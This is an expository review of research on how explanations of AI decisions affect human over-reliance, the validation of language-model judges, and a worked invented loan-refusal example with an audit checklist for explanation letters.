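Kim and colleagues gave each participant eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The responses included a paragraph supporting the answer, three links to sources, both, or neither. The analysis covered 308 people.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, divided high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and asked each person to judge eight answers from an AI model, half of them wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and most participants couldn't solve them. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and an explanation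 arguing both for and against the answer.

| Task | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
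| | Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| | Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| | Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The negative differences come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit.

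Only 119 of the 308 people ever clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may click more often, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which designers can't take for granted in a product.

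Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Other differences between the questions may explain the gap, since only three had contradictory explanations. Still, the result suggests a risk in systems that revise an explanation until it reads well, because removing a contradiction without correcting the answer takes away a clue that the answer is wrong.

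The exam experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that raw reasoning and explanations arguing for the answer significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, and by that measure their results show the reverse. False trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% for explanations arguing for the answer and 40.9% for two-sided ones.

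Over-reliance, the share of *wrong* answers that people accept, gives a different ranking. Explanations arguing for the answer raised it from 54.2% to 58.0%. The rankings differ because these explanations led people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers people accepted.

Two-sided explanations had the lowest figure on both measures, so they are worth trying. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and with so few, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. Overall accuracy was also the same with two-sided explanations as with raw reasoning, at 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for the answer alone.

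Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated 83.0% of the explanations arguing for the answer as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for raw reasoning. Yet a different model had written those explanations afterwards. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. They judged correctly more often, 66.7% of the time, when they found it unhelpful. Asking readers whether an explanation helped may therefore mostly measure how persuasive it was.

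### Explanations written to persuade

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what happens when someone deliberately makes a wrong answer convincing. They had a language model write explanations in various styles for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Then 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a seven-point scale.

The main finding was that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 compared with 4.59) when they said they had based their rating on the explanation. These ratings made up about 65% of the total. When people relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all the ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones.

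People had the most trouble where they were least able to check the answers. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. The same happened in biology, medicine and health, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. Citations, statistics and a neutral tone were generally the most persuasive, while flattery and emotional language were less persuasive. This is a concern because most banks and hospitals would want to send neutral letters with statistics.

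The experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added, because nobody rated the wrong answers without explanations. It also measured stated trust, and a person who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 may not act on it.

### Doctors, and people in a hurry

Earlier experiments had found that text can encourage over-reliance. In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. The system was right 70% of the time. Its advice came alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, or with both.

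Averaged over all cases, accuracy was similar across the four arrangements. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both the text and the heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. Participants still ranked the text highest. They estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate.

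The radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Highly rated explanations helped when the advice was right but did harm when it was wrong. A text can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis, so checking each statement doesn't make the explanation safe. Combining text with a heat map worked best when the explanation was as good or as bad as the advice, raising accuracy by 7.1 points over text alone. Designers can't ensure that every wrong answer comes with a bad explanation, but showing two kinds of evidence gives the doctor a better chance of noticing a wrong answer.

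In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following logical rules. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw the AI's advice immediately and others only after giving their own answer. Without a timer, the timing of the advice made no significant difference to over-reliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and over-relied on it more, although their accuracy was similar.

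Nejadgholi and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of a trade-off between simple and detailed explanations. But it varied when the advice appeared, and every explanation was a single short clause, so it doesn't show that shorter explanations cause over-reliance. A drone operator with twenty seconds to respond is, however, shown to be at risk of over-reliance whatever the length of the text. Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the advice might help, if there is time.

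Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behaviour in the first half of a session to predict who would over-rely in the second half. A test should therefore include many readers. If only four loan officers judge fifty cases each, the results may depend more on those four officers than on the explanation.

### How much explanations help on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received an AI system's answer with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the answer, since they performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with an explanation would outperform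 about 54% of people who saw only the answer.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, and found that studies with a higher risk reported larger gains.

| Studies comparing explanations with the AI's answer alone | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
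| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types of explanation were not significant either.

The meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about texts written by language models, because it selected studies of those three older explanation types. It also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, as in the studies by Kim and Kayser and their colleagues. Because it measured accuracy, it could not detect a rise in over-reliance that leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged, as in the loan officer example.

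Explanations can work well under some conditions even when their average effect is small. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies to see whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people received explanations but never learned the correct answers. It did 0.30 better when they also learned the correct answer after each case, though the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

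Feedback would plausibly help, since people can learn from it which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies provided any, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Banks would also find it hard to provide quick feedback, because borrowers can take years to default.

Explanations may also help and harm the same reader. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with AI advice and gave some of them explanations. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But they also trusted the system's competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct answers more often. Researchers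 can detect these switches only if they record each person's answer before showing the advice.

The more successful additions gave people something to check the answer against, such as a source, a second kind of evidence, a counterargument or the outcome of earlier cases. This fits the income experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people used their own beliefs to judge a prediction. A designer who has room for only one extra condition in a test should probably add one of these aids rather than another style of wording.

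### Language models as judges

Tests with people are too slow to repeat after every change to a prompt, so many developers use another language model as a judge. The judge may score a text (as in Zytek and colleagues' experiment), compare two or more texts (as in the XstrAI experiment), or answer a yes-or-no question about a text.

Automated judges can agree well with people about general conversation, but they agree less with experts about specialist work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski and colleagues had experts and language models compare pairs of answers. The models' judgments of overall quality matched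 those of dietitians 68% of the time and those of clinical psychologists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. Another model also graded the exams, and its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The examiners noticed that the best models' judgments could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. An automated judge that rewards professional style could overrate them too.

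Fan and colleagues had better results with narrower questions. Their judges checked whether each explanation used the intended style and rated how trustworthy it seemed. On 756 examples, the judges' agreement with human annotators was 0.816 for style and 0.823 for the trust ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used the trust ratings to remove the least convincing texts before the experiment, so every explanation of a wrong answer that participants saw had passed the judges. A high trust rating, even one that people agree with, therefore doesn't mean that the reader should trust the answer.

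Automated judges also have known biases. Zheng and colleagues found that a judge may prefer an answer because it comes first or is longer, and they found weaker evidence that judges favour text from their own model. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the method, lists other weaknesses, including outdated knowledge, invented facts and gaps in specialist knowledge. For example, a judge that doesn't know about a recent change in lending rules could mark down a letter that states the current rule correctly.

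### Validating a judge before using it

A designer should test a judge against human ratings from the same kind of explanation and the same kind of reader.

1. *Ask a narrow question.* "Does this letter give the right direction for every factor?" is easier to validate than "Is this a good explanation?" If ordinary software can answer the question, use that instead.
2. *Choose suitable people.* Experts should rate correctness, and members of the intended audience should rate clarity. At least two people should rate each text without seeing the judge's score. If they often disagree with each other, the question needs rewriting.
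3. *Include enough bad explanations.* Serious mistakes may be rare, so plant some, such as a reversed direction in an otherwise excellent letter.
4. *Set half of the ratings aside.* Use the first half to improve the judge's instructions and the second half only for the final test.
5. *Count missed faults and false alarms separately.* Do this for each type of reader and decision as well as overall.
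6. *Look for biases.* Swap the order of two texts, pad one with repetition, or add an impressive but irrelevant statistic, and see whether the verdict changes. A judge from a different model family than the explainer reduces the risk of favouritism.
7. *Fix the passing standard in advance.* Repeat the test whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of explanation changes.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most of the texts are good. If experts accept 90 letters out of 100, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Fan and colleagues used, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

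κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For the judge that accepts everything, both values are 0.90 and κ is 0.

Suppose experts find faults in 40 of 200 letters. The judge catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags 16 of the 160 good ones. It agrees with the experts on 174 letters, or 87% (κ is about 0.62), but it misses a quarter of the faulty ones. If a bank sent 10,000 letters with the same proportion of faulty ones, the judge would miss about 500 of them.

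This judge could still help compare drafts of a prompt, since a draft that produces many more faults would probably score worse. It isn't good enough to approve individual refusal letters by itself. The bank should have staff check a random sample of the letters the judge accepts, because staff who check only the flagged letters would never see the faults it misses.

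## Applying the checklist to a loan refusal

A small invented case shows how the steps fit together, because anyone can recompute its numbers by hand. Suppose a bank scores each loan application with the formula

*s* = 1 − 4*d* − 0.8*m* + 0.2*y*,

where *d* is the applicant's debt as a share of income, *m* is the number of payments missed in the past 24 months, and *y* is the age of the applicant's account in years. The bank turns the score into an approval probability,

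*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ),

and approves the loan if *p* is at least 0.5, which happens whenever *s* is at least 0.

The applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45, missed two payments (13 and 20 months ago), and has had an account for three years. The score is 1 − 1.8 − 1.6 + 0.6 = −1.8, and the approval probability is 0.14, so the bank refuses the loan.

An average applicant at this bank scores 0.4 and has an approval probability of 0.60. Multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between the two applicants on that feature shows how much it contributes to the gap in their scores.

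| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2 |
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.30 | −4 × 0.15 = −0.6 |
| Account age (years) | 3 | 5 | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |

The contributions add up to −2.2, the full change from 0.4 to −1.8. SHAP would give the same figures for this score if it treated the features as independent.

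These figures depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the comparison is with an imaginary applicant who has no debt, no missed payments and a new account, the debt ratio contributes −1.8, the missed payments −1.6 and the account age +0.6. Debt now ranks first, and the account age counts in the applicant's favour. Both sets of figures are correct, so an explanation that ranks the factors has to state which comparison it uses.

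### Why the largest factor makes poor advice

Missed payments contributed most in the comparison with an average applicant, so an explainer might reasonably write "your missed payments caused the refusal". Most people would conclude that they would have got the loan if they hadn't missed any payments. The bank can check this by removing the missed payments from the application and running the formula again.

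| Change to the application | Score | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.8 | 0.14 | Refuse |
| One missed payment instead of two | −1.0 | 0.27 | Refuse |
| No missed payments | −0.2 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Debt ratio of 0.40 | −1.6 | 0.17 | Refuse |
| No missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | Approve |
| No debt at all | 0 | 0.50 | Approve |
| An account 12 years old | 0 | 0.50 | Approve |

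Even with a perfect payment record, this applicant would have needed a debt ratio of 0.40 or less. Paying the arrears now would not reduce the count of two missed payments, because each one counts until it is more than 24 months old.

A method that looks for the fewest changes would do no better. The only single changes that reverse the decision are having no debt and having had the account for nine more years.

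The most useful answer accounts for time, which changes several features at once. In a year, both missed payments will have dropped out of the count and the account will be four years old. If the applicant misses no more payments and the debt ratio stays at 0.45, the score will be 1 − 1.8 + 0.8 = 0, which is just enough for approval. Cutting the debt ratio to 0.35 by then would raise the approval probability to 0.60. A counterfactual that holds the account age at three years would not show this route to approval.

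### The completed checklist

Some checklist entries are the same for every reader. The task is classification, the data are three numbers from a table, and a separate language model writes the text from the figures above. Because there are only three features, a fixed template could produce the applicant's letter just as well. The language model is more useful for answering follow-up questions or describing the same decision to several readers.

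The loan officer at this bank enters the data and can overrule the model, so the officer is both operator and executor. Data subjects, the people whose past loans the model was trained on, need a separate document about the training data.

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Developer | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Decision subject | Operator and executor | Creator | Examiner |
| Possible actions | Correct the file, ask for a review, reapply | Request documents, overrule the model | Change the features, weights or threshold | Request records, require changes |
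| Objective | Find a way to qualify; spot wrong data | Notice when the refusal is wrong | Find weaknesses in the model | Judge whether the refusal followed the bank's rules |
| Evidence | Inputs with dates; tested changes | Inputs, contributions and tested corrections | Formula and contributions under both comparisons | Complete record of the case |
| Output type | Counterfactual | Short contrast with an average applicant | Structured list | Structured narrative |
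| Presentation | Letter | Panel beside the application | Technical note | Report with links to the log |
| Interactivity | Phone call to staff | Can enter corrected values | Can rerun any case | Fixed record |
| Required qualities besides correctness | Actionability, comprehensibility | Compactness, contrastivity | Completeness | Completeness, consistency, translucence |
| Test | Readers name a next step that the model would accept | Officers find mistakes planted in past files | Developers predict scores for changed cases | A colleague with all the records reaches the same verdict |

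The row for possible actions follows a recommendation by Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, and linked 12 categories of information to 60 actions people wanted to take with it. The actions include using the system, doing something outside it (such as calling a pharmacist), and changing one's mind. A designer can write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether people take it. The interviews were with professionals who use such systems, not the patients and students affected by them, so the catalogue is a better guide for the loan officer than for the applicant.

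The applicant's letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. Your two missed payments, in [month] and [month], lowered your score most compared with the average applicant. Your debts, which are 45% of your income, and your three-year-old account also lowered it. Even with no missed payments, you would have qualified only if your debts were 40% of your income or less. We count missed payments for 24 months, even if you have since paid what you owed. If you miss no more, you could qualify in a year with your current debts, because your account will also be older. Our rules may change before then. Reducing your debts would improve your chances. If any of these details are wrong, or you would like a person to review the decision, you can call [number].

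The loan officer needs something shorter, with the results of likely corrections:

> The recommendation is to refuse, because the approval probability is 14% and the threshold is 50%. The gap from the average applicant is −1.2 for missed payments, −0.6 for debt ratio and −0.4 for account age. If one of the two missed payments is a mistake, the probability is 27%. If both are, it is 45%, which is still a refusal. The debt ratio is also worth checking. The model doesn't use savings or a recent change of job.

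The developer's version concerns the formula:

The applicant scored −1.8, below the threshold of 0. One missed payment lowers the score as much as adding 20 percentage points to the debt ratio or taking four years off the account age. The formula gives a payment missed 23 months ago the same weight as one missed last month. Debt ranks first when the applicant is compared with one whose values are all zero. We don't know whether this applicant would have repaid, so we can't conclude from this case that the refusal was an error.

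The examiner receives a record to check against other documents:

> On [date], model version [number] received a debt ratio of 0.45, two missed payments and an account age of three years from [source]. It returned a score of 0.142, below the threshold of 0.50 in [policy]. Officer [name] confirmed the refusal. The attachments include the letter as sent and the model runs that support the letter's advice. This record cannot show how the model treats groups. Account age may be related to the applicant's age, so checking for discrimination requires a large sample of decisions.

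The applicant's letter deliberately leaves out the approval probability. The formula has four unknown numbers, and each exact probability gives one equation linking them. If the letters included these probabilities, four suitably different applicants could compare them and work out the whole formula.

### Auditing a flawed letter

Suppose an evaluator receives a different letter about the same refusal. The letter is polite and clear, but mostly wrong. The evaluator splits it into sentences and checks each one against the figures, a new run of the model or the bank's procedures.

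| Sentence in the letter | Evidence | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refused your application because you missed two payments." | The largest contribution, but only 1.2 of the 2.2 points | Fail | "Your two missed payments lowered your score most, but other factors mattered too." |
| "Your debts, at 45% of your income, also lowered your score." | Contribution of −0.6 against the average | Pass | None |
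| "Your three-year-old account counted in your favour." | Contribution of −0.4 against the average, the comparison used for the other factors | Fail | "Your account is newer than average, which lowered your score." |
| "There is an 86% chance that you would not repay." | The model estimates approval, not repayment | Fail | Delete |
| "With no missed payments, we would have approved you." | The model returns 0.45 | Fail | Add the condition that debts are 40% of income or less |
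| "Pay your arrears now and you can reapply straight away." | The count stays at two, so the result is still 0.14 | Fail | Give the date when both payments drop out |
| "Our model treats all applicants fairly." | One case contains no evidence about this | Fail | Delete, or use a statement that staff have checked against test results |
| "You can ask a member of staff to review this decision on [number]." | The evaluator calls, and the staff know the procedure | Pass | None |

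Software that compares values, directions and order with the evidence would flag the 86% figure and the direction given for account age. It would pass the opening sentence, because missed payments do rank first. The false promises about approval can be detected only by running the model again, and they are also the sentences most likely to make the applicant lose money or time.

A line-by-line audit covers only what is in the letter, so it misses omissions. This letter, for example, doesn't give the dates of the missed payments, so an applicant who had paid on time couldn't tell which record to dispute. The evaluator should therefore check the letter again, against a list of what the applicant needs: the data used, the reasons, a next step and a way to object.

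After the repairs, the evaluator has to run the whole audit again, because changing "in your favour" to "lowered your score" could easily leave another sentence that still praises the applicant's long history with the bank.

### A blank checklist

The form below combines the 2025 classification with the additions from earlier sections. It has a column for evidence because a list of goals is of little use without a way to measure each one, as Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey of Explainable AI*. They suggest pairing every goal with a measure at the start of a project, then settling conflicts between goals and dropping any that are unrealistic.

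| Item | What to write down | Evidence required | Result, name and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Inputs, output, threshold and model version | Copy from the system's log | |
| 2. Explainer | Which model writes the text, and whether it also made the decision | Saved prompt and settings | |
| 3. Reader | Role, expertise, time available and possible actions | Comments from at least one such reader | |
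| 4. Objective | What the reader should be able to do or judge, and by what margin | A planned test that the explanation could fail | |
| 5. Reasons | Factors, directions and sizes, and the comparison behind them | New runs of the system that confirm the main factors | |
| 6. Limits | What the evidence can't show, and what the organisation is withholding | Name of the person who approved each omission | |
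| 7. Format | Output type, layout and way to ask questions | A sample made from a real case | |
| 8. Qualities | Three or four requirements with minimum levels, and what to sacrifice | A measure for each requirement | |
| 9. Statements | Every factual claim in the text | A line-by-line comparison with the evidence | |
| 10. Advice | Every suggested change, and how long it would take | The system's output after that change | |
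| 11. Omissions | Data used, reasons, next step and contact | A reader who can find all four | |
| 12. Reader test | People's decisions with and without the explanation | Separate results for right and wrong outputs | |
| 13. Groups | Quality of explanations for different groups | Scores for each group | |
| 14. Upkeep | Where the text is stored, and what would make it out of date | A retrieved copy and a date for the next test | |

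Each entry in the last column should be a number, a file name or a link to a test result, not just "yes". Items 1, 5, 9 and 10 need checking for each letter, and software can do much of this. The other items mostly apply to a type of letter, so a bank can complete them once for each type and review them when the model, the prompt or the readers change.

### What other instruments would catch

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a 36-item form for describing an explanation method. The form covers what the method can explain, how people interact with it, how usable and safe it is, and how its creators validated it. It describes the method in general, so a bank could complete it once for its whole system without looking at any particular letter.

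*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) presents TAXAL, a five-step guide to explaining systems built on language models. The designer identifies the reader, decides whether the need is mainly for understanding (cognitive), practical use (functional) or true reasons (causal), chooses a suitable kind of explanation, balances the trade-offs, and tests and revises the result in its real setting.

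ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is an international technical specification on explainability. It sets out the aims of different readers of explanations, lists explanation methods, and covers an AI system's life from first plans to retirement.

The table shows where each instrument could reveal problems in the loan case.

| Problem | 2025 classification | Fact Sheets | TAXAL | TS 6254 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
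| Removing the missed payments would not reverse the refusal | Correctness | Conditions for the explanation to hold | Causal dimension | Behavioural accuracy |
| The applicant can't undo missed payments | Actionability | Actionability | Functional dimension | Advice to choose inputs the reader controls |
| Letters could reveal the formula | No row | Information leakage and misuse | Conflict between transparency and privacy | Concerns about security and privacy |
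| The applicant may confuse getting approved with being able to repay | No row | Causality versus actionability | Not separately listed | Possibly over-interpretation |

Sokol and Flach cover side effects best. They recommend asking how many explanations someone would need to copy or game a model. In this case, the phrase "40% of your income or less" reveals one exact point on the line between approval and refusal. Three such points from suitably different applicants would reveal the entire line, even without probabilities. Sokol and Flach suggest blurring thresholds with phrases such as "slightly more", but an applicant told to have "slightly less debt" wouldn't learn how much less or that the missed payments still mattered.

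They also recommend telling people when an explanation isn't causal. Waiting a year will improve this applicant's score, but it won't by itself make the loan more affordable.

The bank would have to treat the language model that writes the letter as a separate explanation method, and complete Sokol and Flach's sheet for it as well as for the linear formula. Sokol and Flach call faithfulness *soundness*, and say it doesn't apply when the explanation comes directly from the model, for example as the weights of a linear formula. If the bank completed the sheet only for its formula, it might mark soundness as "not applicable" and overlook errors the language model introduces when it turns the weights into a letter, as happened in the flawed letter.

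TAXAL includes a very similar case, a chatbot that screens people for housing or unemployment benefits. Its sample counterfactual is "If your income were below X, you would qualify". That pattern suits a rule with one cut-off. If the bank used it for missed payments, no value of X would be correct, because the applicant would be refused even with no missed payments. A designer would find this out by running the model, but not just by choosing "counterfactual" from the list of methods.

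In TS 6254's terms, the same mistake is a failure of *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. An applicant who reads that missed payments caused the refusal would expect approval without them, but the model would still refuse.

The specification's definition of an explanation poses a risk for lenders. Under it, an explanation can express either a *rationale*, which identifies what affected the decision, or a *justification*, which is sufficient to choose that decision but may not be what the system used. A refusal letter could therefore count as an explanation even if it gave a good reason that wasn't the bank's actual reason. A bank that uses this vocabulary should specify that it wants a rationale, which is also what the law generally requires.

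ISO/IEC also use a loan applicant as an example of an end user, and say that explanations for end users can prioritize comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. The letter can leave out the exponential function without harm, but naming only the factor under the applicant's control would be harmful. "Reduce your debts" is easy to understand, and debt is the only feature the applicant can change immediately, but on today's figures the applicant would have to pay off all of it to be approved.

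The table of contents of a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft lists an annex on concerns such as confirmation bias, excessive persuasion and information overload. These are good subjects for the reader test, and the 2025 classification has no rows for them.

### Whether checklists work

A completed checklist doesn't prove that an explanation is good. The team behind the flawed letter could have named its audience, chosen a counterfactual, promised correctness and actionability, and still told the applicant something false. *TAXAL*'s own medical example covers all three dimensions for both doctors and patients, but it contains a similar error. The system diagnoses heart conditions, yet one of the sample explanations for patients is about asthma and an inhaler.

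*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) warns against a "tick-box" approach, in which people believe that answering the questions guarantees compliance. The paper's training programme uses its checklist only to help people notice issues, and sets aside time for them to discuss and disagree. Discussion helps people choose an objective, but running the model is a quicker and more reliable way to check a claim such as "we would have approved you".

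Advocates of checklists often cite their use in other fields. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites evidence that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist significantly reduced deaths and complications. It also cites a study in which CONSORT, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, made reports more complete on 22 items. Sokol and Flach make a similar argument, citing lists that help surgical teams account for their instruments after an operation.

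The surgical examples involve actions that someone can confirm on the spot, such as counting instruments. Items 1 and 10 of the blank checklist are similar, because someone can check whether the log exists and whether the model approves the changed application. The question "Is the explanation suitable for its reader?" is much harder to answer by looking. The CONSORT result, which concerns what researchers reported, is a closer comparison for most of the form. By analogy, a checklist might improve a bank's records without improving its letters.

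Checklists have also been misused or ignored in aviation, medicine and structural engineering, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) warn that AI checklists may be misused unless they meet the needs of the people who complete them. Their study therefore involved 48 practitioners in designing a fairness checklist. In a later paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues add that general-purpose resources can be too vague to use in a particular setting. A lender would need to adapt the blank form, for example by adding its rules on how long missed payments count.

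No published experiment appears to test whether the 2025 classification, the Fact Sheets or TAXAL leads to better explanations. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave that to future work, and Sokol and Flach hoped to validate their list through feedback from its users. Sokol and Flach also suggest that such a list could have prevented some of the problems researchers found in LIME, including unstable explanations. This is plausible, but they made the suggestion after those problems were known.

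Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write that their use cases "validate the framework's capacity" to guide design. But they acknowledge that the medical scenario is simulated, that nobody has validated the framework across real domains, and that its mapping of methods to dimensions relies on qualitative judgement. The cases show that people can describe many situations in TAXAL's terms, which is a much weaker result.

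Two studies evaluated related tools, but neither measured whether a person affected by a decision ends up better informed. In *iSee* (2024), six people who had designed or managed AI systems judged whether a tool that recommends explanation methods was useful and easy to use. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), 16 participants in a controlled experiment improved a model's documentation with or without an aid called DocML, and the researchers compared the resulting documents.

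Little is known about what evaluators in a bank would need. *ExCritique* (2026) draws on interviews with nine people about judging AI-written explanations, but five were research scientists at large technology companies and the other four were academics. Three of the nine had not had to judge the quality of explanations directly.

A fairly simple experiment could test the checklist. Designers would write letters about the same set of refusals, including some in which removing the largest factor would not reverse the decision. One group would work as usual, another would use the checklist, and a third would have no checklist but could rerun the model as often as they liked. Readers who didn't know which group had written a letter would then name the applicant's best next step, and the researchers would enter that step into the model to see whether it changed the decision. If the group that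 could rerun the model did as well as the checklist group, the benefit would probably come from running the model, and banks could use a much shorter form.
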